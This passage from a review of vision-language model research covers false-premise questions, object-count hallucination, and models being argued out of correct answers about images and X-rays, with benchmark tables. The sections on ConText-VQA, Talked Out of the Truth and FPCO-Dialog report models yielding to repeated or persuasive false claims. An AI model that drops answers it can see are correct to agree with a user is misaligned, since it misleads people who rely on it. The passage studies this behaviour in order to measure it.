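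*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three 7-billion-parameter models with instructions instead of questions. The instructions misstated the number of objects in a picture, much as Loftus had misstated the number of demonstrators. For instance, a model was asked to describe "the four waterlilies" in a picture with three. The test used only pictures in which the model had counted the objects correctly when asked. Even so, the models' descriptions used the false number in 42.6 percent of cases for LLaVA-OneVision, 56.5 percent for Qwen2-VL and 64.1 percent for Janus-Pro. The models usually gave the true count when the picture had two to four objects, but used the false number 80 to 90 percent of the time when it had more. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

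The models also gave the correct number a lower probability when there were more objects. In two of the three models, a lower probability was moderately correlated with accepting the false number. This fits the PVFH-Bench result for look-alikes, since in both tests the premise had the most influence where the visual evidence was least clear.

The same researchers largely removed the error by disabling a few attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one token to another. Disabling three to ten heads per model cut the use of the false number to between 1.4 and 10.2 percent and raised the share of replies with the true count to at least 70 percent. The models' ability to count when asked for the number directly hardly changed. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision, which have the same language model but different vision components, shared half of their ten most influential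 heads. The false number therefore seems to reach the replies mainly because the language model tends to copy from the prompt.

A model that gives a wrong answer can also contain information about the missing object. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, used pairs of images, one with an object and one with that object removed by an editing program, and asked questions like "What color is the dog?" They tested Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemma-4-26B, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. A simple classifier used data on which experts the model favored for the word "dog", before the model had written anything. Given one image with the dog and one without, the classifier ranked the pair correctly more than 99 percent of the time for both models. On a second collection of images, this fell to 81 percent for Qwen and 78 percent for Gemma,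 so some of the near-perfect result may depend on how the first collection was made.

When the classifier indicated that the object was missing, the researchers asked the question again and told the model to check whether the object was there. Qwen's accuracy on the first collection rose from 66.8 to 89.0 percent and Gemma's from 80.0 to 93.4 percent. Just telling the models to look carefully helped less.

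Models make this error even without a forced choice, though a forced choice may make it more likely. None of these experiments gave the same model the same false premise both with and without a list of options, so the size of any such effect is unknown. A request for a color or a description also puts some pressure on the model to supply one.

### Other kinds of false premise

The tests so far cover objects and counts. For *HaloQuest* (2024), annotators wrote free-form questions about unusual photographs and AI-generated pictures. Its evaluation set has 304 questions with a false premise and 183 "visually challenging" ones, whose answers are hard to see. The figures are the percentages of replies that human graders marked correct.

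| Model | False premise | Visually challenging |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (13B) | 2.3 | 30.6 |
| BEiT-3 | 24.1 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4 | 64.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.4 | 57.3 |

The three commercial models did better on questions with false premises than on difficult questions with true ones, while the open models in the table did worse. This suggests that catching false premises was a separate skill from seeing detail, and in 2024 the commercial models were far better at it. The commercial models were scored only on the pictures without people, so the comparison isn't exact. The annotators also discarded or rewrote questions that were too easy for existing models, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to ordinary use.

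Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, sorted false premises into three levels and thirteen subtypes:

- **Perceptual:** whether an object exists, its visual attributes, number and state, any text in the image, and the meaning of symbols.
- **Cognitive:** spatial relations, interactions, parts and wholes, emotions, and the type of scene.
- **Reasoning:** logical relations and common-sense knowledge.

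An AI model extracted a true premise from each image and wrote a caption around it. A language model then wrote a question that stated either the true premise or a false replacement and asked about something else. Because some questions have true premises, the test also measures false alarms. The paper doesn't give the false-alarm rate directly, but it gives the overall accuracy, the share of flagged questions that had a false premise, and the share of unflagged questions that had a true one.

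The false alarm rate can be calculated from those three figures, which are 75.9, 84.0 and 70.9 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If *s* is the share of questions the model flagged, then 75.9 = 84.0*s* + 70.9(1 − *s*), so *s* is about 0.38. Correct flags make up 0.38 × 0.84 = 0.32 of all questions, and missed false premises make up 0.62 × 0.291 = 0.18. Half the questions therefore had a false premise, and the figures for the other models give the same result. The rates, in percent, are as follows.

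| Model | Accuracy | False premises detected | False alarms on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.4 | 32 | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.9 | 50 | 19 |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.0 | 54 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9 | 64 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training | 79.5 | 70 | 11 |

LLaVA-1.5 has a higher accuracy than LLaVA-OneVision, but it also raises nearly three times as many false alarms.

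Every model was most accurate at the reasoning level. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84.3 percent there, 77.7 percent at the perceptual level and 71.2 percent at the cognitive level. One possible reason is that a model can detect a premise that defies common sense from the text alone, but must check the image to detect a false claim about who is holding what.

Models scored much lower on charts. For *CHARTHAL*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), who are not the PVFH-Bench team, wrote 1,062 free-form questions about charts from scientific papers. Some questions ask about a year or category that the chart doesn't include, so the premise is unsupported. Others open with a statement that the chart contradicts, and some have nothing to do with the chart. The models got no hint that a question might be unanswerable. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

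| Model | Sound question | Missing information | Contradicted statement | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.8 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 23.1 |
| o4-mini | 67.4 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.0 | 36.9 | 6.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.6 | 69.8 | 19.1 | 65.1 |

The two models that were best at sound questions were poor at everything else. Setting GPT-5 to high reasoning effort barely changed its overall score, from 34.4 to 34.5 percent. Reasoning clearly hurt performance on PVFH-Bench, but that test compared reasoning with no reasoning, while GPT-5 reasons at either setting.

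The contradicted-statement scores partly reflect a strict scoring rule. A model that read the chart correctly and gave the right number would still score zero if it didn't point out the contradiction. Misreading the chart may also have lowered the scores, since a model that gets a third of the sound questions wrong will sometimes miss a contradiction.

### Training models to object

One suspected cause is that training questions nearly always ask about things that are there. Shen, He and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Describe, Don't Ask* about methods that teach models to see fine detail using thousands of questions about specific regions of images. A model that has only seen "What color is the bicycle?" next to a picture of a bicycle gets no practice in saying that there isn't one. The researchers replaced the questions with general instructions to describe a region. The resulting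 model was less easily misled about absent objects in the examples they give, but they report no error rate.

Training models directly on false premises works. Four older open models improved after training on *HaloQuest*'s questions, and none got worse overall on a standard set of ordinary questions. The 8-billion-parameter BLIP2 rose from 5.0 to 33.0 percent on false premises. *Judge Before Answer* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages, first on worked examples that analyze the premise before answering, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded the right format, a correct answer and coherent reasoning. Detection rose by about six points and false alarms did not increase. But the same automatic process produced the training and test questions, so the gain might be smaller on questions written by people.

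Larger gains have come with lower accuracy on questions whose premises are true. Khayatan and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on pairs of answers to prefer the one that fits the image. In the version that gave more weight to clear-cut pairs, accuracy on a separate test, CP-Bench, rose from 19.2 to 75.0 percent for false-premise questions but fell from 88.0 to 69.6 percent for true-premise questions. If one question in twenty had a false premise, the model's overall accuracy would drop from about 85 to 70 percent.

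## False descriptions repeated or argued for in conversation

A user who misreads an image may keep calling a train a bus, or argue that it is one. Two tests from 2026 measure how models respond to such persistent false claims. Both tests leave the image unaltered and put the error in the text, so a model needs both the text and the image to detect it.

### The same false description seven times

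*FPCO-Dialog* (September 2026) uses 1,080 photographs, with ten questions about one object in each, or 10,800 in total. The user describes the object correctly in the first three questions, for example as a train, and incorrectly in the other seven, for example as a bus. The false description differs from the true one by a word or a short phrase, and the question is always about something else, such as whether the vehicle is at a platform. The model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own replies.

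When the user asked about a train but called it a "bus", GPT-5.4 replied, "Yes, it appears to be at a station platform." Qwen3.6-Plus replied that it was a train, not a bus. The researchers call the first kind of reply cooperation and the second correction. A reply can correct the user and still answer the question. For example, Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that a "cat" was a dog, then confirmed that its mouth was slightly open.

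Two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored every reply, and the researchers averaged the two scores. The models received the true and false descriptions but not the picture. On a sample of 360 replies, they agreed with two human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

The table shows how often eight of the 20 models corrected the user, as a percentage of replies. The last three columns cover all seven false turns, grouped by what the user got wrong.

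| Model | First false turn | All seven | Identity | Attribute | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 70.3 | 68.8 | 96.0 | 79.7 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.6 | 64.9 | 92.7 | 73.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.0 | 63.3 | 90.1 | 71.0 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.3 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 64.5 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.2 | 85.5 | 46.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.8 | 29.4 | 41.6 | 37.4 | 9.3 |
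| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 29.9 | 16.9 | 28.6 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 13.9 | 9.0 | 0.8 |

Newer models didn't reliably correct more false descriptions. GPT-5 left 86 percent of false identities uncorrected, compared with 15 percent for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 probably answers the question it was asked without correcting the description, which would fit its poor record on questions that open with a false statement about a chart. It is unlikely to be so much worse than GPT-4o at telling a train from a bus. The researchers also capped GPT-5's replies at 512 tokens or somewhat more, so some may have been cut short if hidden reasoning counted toward the cap.

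During the three correct turns, the models needlessly corrected the user only about 1 percent of the time. But those turns all came before the first false one, so this figure doesn't measure whether a model that has begun correcting a user would then reject a true description.

For half of the models, the correction rate fell by more than five percentage points between the first false turn and the last. Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell the most, from 29.9 to 14.0 percent, mostly at the second false turn. GPT-5.4 fell from 36.8 to 26.7 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 65 percent throughout. A fall doesn't necessarily mean that repetition led the model to accept the false description. People who have pointed out once that the bus is a train often don't repeat the correction, and the averages don't separate cases where the model had already objected from cases where it never did.

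The user calls the object a train three times before calling it a bus, so a model could detect a possible error from the text alone. The inconsistency isn't proof, since a picture may contain both a train and a bus, but it may have made these errors easier to catch than the same errors in an opening question, which has no earlier text to compare against.

### False locations are the hardest

The 20 models corrected, on average, about 56 percent of false identities, 41 percent of false attributes such as color, and 15 percent of false locations. A wrong location is often easy to ignore. When a user asked whether "the gray road bicycle on the right" had drop handlebars, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview confirmed that it did, without correcting the location. If the picture has only one gray road bicycle, the model can find it without the words "on the right". A wrong identity is harder to ignore because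 a noun such as "bus" is the main clue to which object the user means.

The size of the gap depends on the wording. The researchers wrote two alternative sets of false descriptions for 30 of the images and tested three models on them. On average, the models corrected 75.3 percent of false identities, 73.1 percent of false attributes and 58.6 percent of false locations. Location was still the hardest, but the difference between identity and attribute nearly disappeared. In the main test, no model corrected more than 34.2 percent of false locations at the first false turn, so the 58.6 percent average suggests that many of the original location errors were unusually easy to overlook or excuse.

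The overall correction rate was only slightly lower for pictures with overlapping objects (35 percent) than for those with a single clear object (39 percent). For attributes, it fell from 50 to 34 percent, perhaps because a model has to match the color to the right object among several.

*FPCO-Dialog* doesn't test whether each model could identify the object. A model that accepts the user's word "bus" may have misread the picture, detected the error but treated it as harmless, or deferred to the user. The researchers therefore don't equate cooperation with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence.

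### Arguing a model out of a correct answer

In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven answered correctly. Building their test, ConText-VQA, from these questions removed most of the uncertainty about whether the models could interpret the photographs.

For each question they chose a wrong option to argue for, namely the one to which the models had given the second-highest confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote messages of four kinds:

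- **Repetition:** insisting on the wrong answer without giving a reason.
- **Logical:** a seemingly rational argument that misreads details of the picture.
- **Credibility:** a claim to be an expert.
- **Emotional:** evocative language that makes the wrong answer feel right.

In one photograph the highest bird is flying, but the researchers sent the model messages with arguments that it is sitting. The logical argument is based on the bird's "stationary posture" and the lack of motion blur. The researchers sent up to four messages of the same kind in a row and stopped as soon as the model changed its answer.

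The table gives the percentage of correct answers that models abandoned. The columns for the four kinds of message cover the first round only.

| Model | Repetition | Logical | Credibility | Emotional | Mean, round 1 | Mean, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.7 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 30.1 | 33.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 24.4 | 54.6 | 41.3 | 20.9 | 35.3 | 49.9 |
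| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.2 | 57.4 | 40.9 | 26.1 | 35.6 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.2 | 80.8 | 74.4 | 44.4 | 69.7 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | 89.5 | 83.4 | 76.7 | 72.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.1 | 86.0 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 88.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that one message overturned an average of 48.2 percent of correct answers across all eleven models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers turned off reasoning where a model offered it.

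Most of the effect came from the first message. When GPT-4o received one persuasive message followed by three neutral ones, it abandoned 31.3 percent of its answers by the end, nearly as many as after four persuasive messages. When all four rounds used neutral paragraphs of the same length, GPT-4o lost only 3 percent of its correct answers and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost less than 5 percent, so longer prompts were not the cause.

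Zhang and colleagues conclude that closed models are especially weak against repetition. That is true of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite pattern, and GPT-4o-mini was swayed by every tactic. As with the two-option leading questions, GPT-4o may also have followed the user's instruction without accepting the claim as true, because the user states in the repetition message what the answer "should be" and the model could reply only by choosing an option.

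A standing instruction to examine the picture carefully and answer based on what it shows helped a little. It raised the average accuracy of the four closed models by 4.4 to 8.6 percentage points after one round.

### What a correct first answer rules out

A model may correctly say that the bird in a photograph is flying, then say that it is sitting after one message about the same photograph. Poor vision is a bad explanation for this change because the model has already shown that it can get the answer. Having the first answer for comparison is an advantage over *FPCO-Dialog*.

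The argument holds only if the first answer came from the picture. In ConText-VQA, eleven models chose the right one of four options, so luck is very unlikely, but they might share a language prior that favors the right answer. Some questions also depend on general knowledge, and on those a message can mislead a model about the world without affecting how it interprets the picture. Models gave way after one message on 78.1 percent of questions that needed reasoning or knowledge, compared with 47.9 percent of those about recognizing an object, which are the fairest test of whether text can override what a model sees. These figures are approximate, because the published rates by type, weighted by the number of questions, average about 56 percent instead of 48.

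Luck is a much larger problem in *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models that reason before answering. The images were clock faces, mathematical figures, pathology images and pictures used to test for stereotypes. This study too kept only the questions that a model first answered correctly, but selected them separately for each model. When the user's false claim came with the question, Gemini 3 Flash adopted it in 17.0 percent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40.1 percent, GPT-5.4-Mini in 43.4 percent and Mistral Small 4 in 59.6 percent. When the claim came after the model had answered, the rate rose to 51.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 36.9 to 10.8 percent for Grok 4.2.

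Bare assertion worked well, as it did with GPT-4o. When the wrong answer was stated along with the question, the models accepted it 57.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 45.1 percent for claims of authority and 39.8 percent for claims that other people agreed.

On the pathology images, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning gave way in 95.7 percent of cases when the user disputed its correct answer. Many of these cases may not show a user talking the model out of something it saw, because the correct answer may have been a lucky guess. The questions were yes-or-no, and without pressure the model answered only 94 of 150 correctly, when random guessing would get about 75 right. If it knew *k* of the answers and guessed the rest at random, then *k* + (150 − *k*)/2 = 94, so it knew 38 and guessed the other 56 correctly. The same calculation for GPT-5.4-Mini, which answered 83 correctly, gives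 16 known answers and 67 lucky guesses.

Islam and colleagues instead attribute the high pathology rates to how easily a model can reinterpret such images. The two explanations are compatible, and another of their experiments fits the guessing account. For questions on which three of the models had given way under every kind of pressure, they replaced the reasoning the models produced under pressure with the reasoning they had produced without it. This restored 79.2 percent of the answers about mathematical figures but only 31.4 percent of those about pathology.

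### When giving way is reasonable

Whether a model is wrong to give in when a user contradicts it depends on how clear the picture is, because users often know things about a picture that it doesn't show clearly. Suppose a model is 95 percent sure that a folded paper on a bench is a newspaper, and the user says it is a magazine. If users say this 20 times as often when the paper is a magazine as when it isn't, the odds for a newspaper fall from 19:1 to 19:20, and the model should be undecided. If it had started out 99.9 percent sure, it should still be about 98 percent sure after the same remark.

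Neither of the two main studies measures how ambiguous its images are. For *FPCO-Dialog*, the researchers checked every item by hand and required false identities to be clearly incompatible with the true ones, so a woman could become a man but not a girl. That should remove most borderline names. In ConText-VQA, requiring eleven models to agree removes many unclear images, but the messages argue for the most plausible wrong option, which tends to exploit any ambiguity that remains. Human annotators checked the messages for grammar and offensive content but did not check the images for ambiguity.

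Zhang and colleagues' examples suggest that models resist false claims better when the visual evidence is clear. Nearly all models accepted a false claim about a moving train, where the visual cues were subtle, but most rejected one about a plainly visible kite. The instructions for writing the messages also called for invented technical findings, such as a fake result from object-detection software, and a model that cannot check such a result might reasonably give it some weight. Plain repetition adds no evidence, yet it still overturned 49.1 percent of correct answers in the first round.

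### The same pressure with and without a picture

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, compared how often user pressure changed models' answers about a picture and about a written description of it. The yes-or-no questions covered the existence, number, position and color of objects. After the model answered, the user voiced an opinion, usually a hesitant one such as "I think the answer is [yes or no] but I'm really not sure". The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

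| Model | Picture | Description |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 19.4 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 13.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 12.4 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.7 | 2.1 |

All five models were more easily swayed about pictures than about text descriptions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the description states the fact needed to answer the question, while the model has to find that fact in the picture. The rates also count changes from a wrong answer to a right one, and most of the models started with more wrong answers about pictures.

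Pi and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' lower confidence about images, since developers train them on far more text. To test this, they reduced the resolution of the pictures to a sixteenth. In a broader set of questions, the share of changed answers rose from 18.6 to 22.3 percent for LLaMA3-LLaVA-Next-8B and from 11.1 to 12.5 percent for the largest InternVL2 model. The effect is small, but consistent with models deferring more when images are less clear.

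They also found that training a model to resist misleading users can make it resist correct ones. After ordinary training on misleading opinions, wrong users could overturn only 0.6 percent of Qwen2-VL-7B's correct answers, down from 13.0 percent, but correct users could fix only 6.2 percent of its wrong answers, down from 34.4 percent. A second version learned to describe the picture and judge whether the user was misleading or correcting it before answering. Wrong users overturned 3.5 percent of its correct answers, and correct users fixed 28.9 percent of its wrong ones.

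## One question misled through text or through an image

In the conversation tests, the error was always in the user's words, never in the picture. Three other tests keep the task the same and put the misleading material in either text or an image. This allows a more direct comparison, but none includes a check that the text and the image are equally misleading.

### Misleading paragraphs before a question

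*PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) contains about 100,000 yes-or-no questions about pictures, each built around a misleading item chosen to suit the picture. For a photograph of a black motorcycle and a red bus, the researchers needed a false color for the motorcycle. They had GPT-4o mini expand a short list of colors to 35, then removed the true one. CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures and phrases into comparable vectors, scored how closely each remaining phrase, such as "a photo of red motorcycle", matched the photograph. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and a higher score means a closer match. Red scored highest, presumably because of the bus, with 0.182 to silver's 0.179. POPE's adversarial questions are instead based on which objects usually appear together, so they can ask about a car in an indoor photograph of a person.

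The motorcycle photograph then gets two questions, "Is the motorcycle in the image red?" and the same question with "black". There are four versions of the test, which the researchers call modes:

- **Plain:** the question alone, about an ordinary photograph.
- **Specious text:** a paragraph before the question makes a misleading generalization, such as "red motorcycles frequently zip through the streets". Liu and colleagues first called this "inaccurate context".
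- **Contradictory text:** the paragraph says something false about the photograph itself.
- **Strange image:** the question alone, about one of 750 AI-generated pictures that defy common sense, such as a car with square wheels.

In both text modes, the prompt also included an instruction to follow the image if the paragraph conflicted with it. Users rarely give such an instruction, so the scores may be higher than they would be in ordinary use.

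The main score, the PhD Index, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If *Y* is the share of correct answers to questions whose answer is yes, and *N* the share for questions whose answer is no, then

PhD Index = 2*YN* / (*Y* + *N*).

A program that always answers yes has an *N* of zero and so an index of zero, while random guessing gives 0.5. On the plain questions LLaVA-1.5 had a *Y* of 0.95 and an *N* of 0.30. Its accuracy was therefore about 62 percent, but its index was only 0.44. (The formula gives 0.46 for these two figures. The published value is an average over five kinds of question, about objects, attributes, emotions, positions and counts.)

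The table gives the index by mode for eight of the models, from the supplement to *PhD*. All eight date from 2023 or 2024, and the three closed models answered only a random sample of 2,000 questions.

| Model | Plain | Specious text | Contradictory text | Strange image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
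| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Molmo | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

A contradictory paragraph drastically lowered the weakest models' scores. Qwen-VL scored 0.16, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it was mostly giving the paragraph's answer. Even the specious text, which need not contradict the photograph, lowered its score by 0.26. GPT-4o's score dropped very little in either text mode.

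### Strange pictures are sound evidence

The last column shows the effect of a model's language prior rather than of misleading images. If a picture shows a car with square wheels and someone asks whether the wheels are square, the right answer is "yes", and neither the picture nor the question contains a false premise. A model that answers "no" has been misled by its language prior, the expectation that cars have round wheels. Although the experimenters altered the image, this error is similar to following a false paragraph, since in both cases something other than the picture decides the answer.

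The column is also hard to compare with the others because the strange images come with their own questions, while the first three modes share the same photographs and questions. The oddities tend to be large and obvious, whereas the plain questions use plausible wrong answers selected by CLIP. That may be why Molmo and Qwen-VL did slightly better on strange images than on ordinary ones.

Yes-bias also affects the scores, because the correct answer is yes when the question names the strange feature. LLaVA-1.5 confirmed 90 percent of the strange features but rejected only 41 percent of the ordinary features that the pictures lacked. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the opposite problem. Its accuracy on yes-questions fell from 81 percent for ordinary photographs to 55 percent for strange images, while its accuracy on no-questions fell only from 85 to 79 percent. It often answered no when asked whether the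 square wheels were square, but was much less likely to answer yes when asked whether they were round.

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a better-controlled test built from 300 pairs of generated images. The images in each pair differ only in the anomaly, such as a chicken with six wings instead of two, and the question is the same for both. If a model is right about the ordinary chicken and wrong about the other, the wording can't be the reason. A multiple-choice version offers the true answer, the common-sense answer and two other wrong answers, so the researchers can count how many errors are reversions to common sense. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and report that even strong models often reverted to the common-sense answer.

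For ContraSense, another test from 2026, Lin, Su and colleagues (*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*) asked six multiple-choice questions about each picture and scored the picture by the model's worst result. GPT-4.1 scored 60.0 percent on strange images and 86.1 percent on ordinary ones, while people scored 96.0 percent on the strange images. The models are old, and part of the gap between strange and ordinary images is due to how easy the ordinary questions were. When the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise, the models still averaged over 95 percent on one type of ordinary question. They could answer those questions from the language prior alone, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model used the picture.

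*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) argues that models see the anomaly but answer from habit, rather than failing to see it. On *CDH-Bench*, three models were 15 to 22 percentage points more likely to produce the right answer at least once in eight tries than in a single try. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because repeated guessing also raises the chance of being right once. Someone guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in eight tries about 90 percent of the time.

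However, a model shouldn't ignore its prior. The expectation that a chicken has two wings causes errors on a picture of a six-winged chicken, but it helps with a blurred photograph of an ordinary one. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) warns that weakening the prior everywhere may cause new errors on ordinary pictures.

### Reports and X-rays with the wrong finding

In PhD the only misleading input is text. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, also used images that could mislead. They took 240 chest X-rays, and for each one a radiologist confirmed the true finding and chose a plausible false one. A model had to pick one of 12 labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding", first from the X-ray alone and then with something extra. The extra material was of five kinds, each in a reliable and a misleading version:

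- **Indication:** the clinical reason for taking the X-ray.
- **Earlier report:** the written report on a previous X-ray.
- **Preliminary note:** a short draft reading of the current X-ray.
- **Earlier X-ray:** one from the same patient (reliable), or one from a different patient with the false finding (misleading).
- **Arrow:** a mark on the current X-ray, pointing to the true finding or somewhere else.

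For the misleading texts, the radiologist rewrote the originals to suggest the false finding and left the other details unchanged. Including the X-ray-only condition, there are eleven conditions and 2,522 test items, slightly fewer than 11 × 240 because the arrows didn't suit every case.

Lee and colleagues tested ten models in the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They took the cases each model got right from the X-ray alone and counted how often the extra material made the model's answer wrong. They also counted how many of these wrong answers matched the planted finding. The table gives average percentages across the ten models.

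| Extra material | Overturned, reliable version | Overturned, misleading version | New errors matching the planted finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary note | 13.3 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| Earlier report | 28.1 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Indication | 31.3 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2 | 35.7 | 18.0 |
| Arrow | 42.4 | 61.7 | 16.5 |

Misleading text didn't always overturn more answers than misleading images, since the arrow overturned as many as the earlier report. The two differed more clearly in which wrong answers the models gave. Pooled over all models, 74.6 percent of the errors after misleading text matched the planted finding, compared with 17.6 percent after misleading images. The share was higher after misleading text in every model.

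An earlier X-ray from the wrong patient overturned 35.7 percent of correct answers, but one from the right patient (the reliable column) still overturned 29.2 percent. Most of the disruption therefore came from adding a second X-ray at all, and only 6.5 points came from its being the wrong one. For earlier reports, the difference between the wrong patient's and the right patient's was 32.8 points. The reliable versions aren't perfect controls, because a patient's condition can change between visits, so even a genuine earlier X-ray may not show the current finding.

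The models were also very poor at reading X-rays. From the X-ray alone, they chose the right label in 8.3 to 35.8 percent of cases, and guessing among the 12 labels would give 8.3 percent. Many of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which can change when anything in the prompt changes. The calculation used earlier for the pathology images, with 12 options instead of two, suggests that GPT-5.5 knew about 58 of its 73 correct answers and guessed the other 15, while Claude Opus 4.7 knew about 34 of its 51 and guessed 17. Leaving out the models that scored below 20 percent barely changed the gap between text and images, which was still 55.9 points.

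Relying on a written note about an X-ray is reasonable for a model that can read only a quarter of X-rays correctly. An instruction can partly reduce this reliance. Lee and colleagues reran the 73 cases with a prompt telling GPT-5.5 to prefer the image whenever the context disagreed. Misleading notes then overturned 41.1 percent of its answers, down from 76.7 percent, and misleading reports overturned 37.0 percent, down from 54.8 percent. A prompt that only described the current image as the primary evidence made no clear difference.

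### A false statement on top of a strange picture

*V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from PVFH-Bench, tests whether a model that already expects round wheels does worse when the user also says the wheels are round. It uses about 4,000 questions (the paper gives the total as both 4,020 and 4,026), divided equally among three levels. Half of the questions are multiple-choice and half are open-ended.

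At level 1, for example, the picture shows a blue banana and the question is neutral. At level 2, the banana is the usual yellow, but the text says something false about it. At level 3, the banana is blue again and the text says it is yellow, so both the text and the language prior contradict the picture. The last two columns give the average accuracy of the 12 models in percent, calculated from the published results.

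| Level | Picture | Text | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strange | Neutral | 74.4 | 67.4 |
| 2 | Ordinary | False | 73.3 | 57.4 |
| 3 | Strange | False, but fits common sense | 70.2 | 58.3 |

The image changes at level 2 and changes back at level 3, although Wang, He and colleagues describe the levels as steadily harder. The fairest comparison is between levels 1 and 3, which differ mainly in the added false text. That text lowered accuracy by 4 points in multiple choice and 9 points in open-ended questions. These drops are modest next to those that contradictory paragraphs caused in the older models in PhD.

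The averages also hide large differences between models. On multiple-choice questions, ByteDance's Seed 1.6 fell from 62.3 percent at level 1 to 50.7 percent at level 3, GPT-5.1 stayed at about 77 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.1 to 95.4 percent. A text that contradicts an obvious oddity may draw attention to it, though the experiment can't confirm this.

The task itself probably explains much of the low open-ended scores at level 2. In the multiple-choice version, a model can choose between the picture and the false statement, but in the open-ended version it has to explain the scene as if the statement were true. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.2 percent on the multiple-choice version and 40.4 percent on the open-ended one. As with the forced-choice questions about magazines, some of these open-ended answers may come from following the instruction rather than misreading the picture.

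V-FAT has no ordinary pictures with neutral questions. Without them, we can't tell how many level 1 errors come from the language prior and how many from ordinary difficulty in seeing. PhD has that baseline, but it doesn't combine strange pictures with false text. A complete design would show the same objects in both ordinary and strange pictures, and test each picture with both a neutral question and false text.

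*V-FAT* also introduces a Visual Robustness Score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and "resistance", which is the share of answers that avoid the planted error. Every correct answer avoids the planted error, so neither resistance nor the combined score can be lower than accuracy. A model with 60 percent accuracy that gave the planted answer 10 percent of the time would score 0.72. The score therefore penalizes other errors less than the planted one, and plain accuracy is easier to interpret.

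### Were the text and the images equally misleading?

In *MC-CXR*, the misleading text almost certainly conveyed the false finding more clearly than the misleading images did. A note that names pneumonia gives the label in a word that all ten models can read. An X-ray showing pneumonia has to be interpreted, and on average the models named the right finding only 24 percent of the time. If planted findings are as hard to recognize as real ones, even a model that ignored the current X-ray and answered entirely from the wrong patient's would give the planted finding only about a quarter of the time. The 18 percent in the table isn't far below that. An arrow is a weaker cue still, because it marks a place without naming a finding.

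Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how recognizable the planted finding was in the misleading images. A second reader agreed in all 51 cases checked that the misleading indication and report implied the planted finding, but did not check the earlier X-rays or the arrows.

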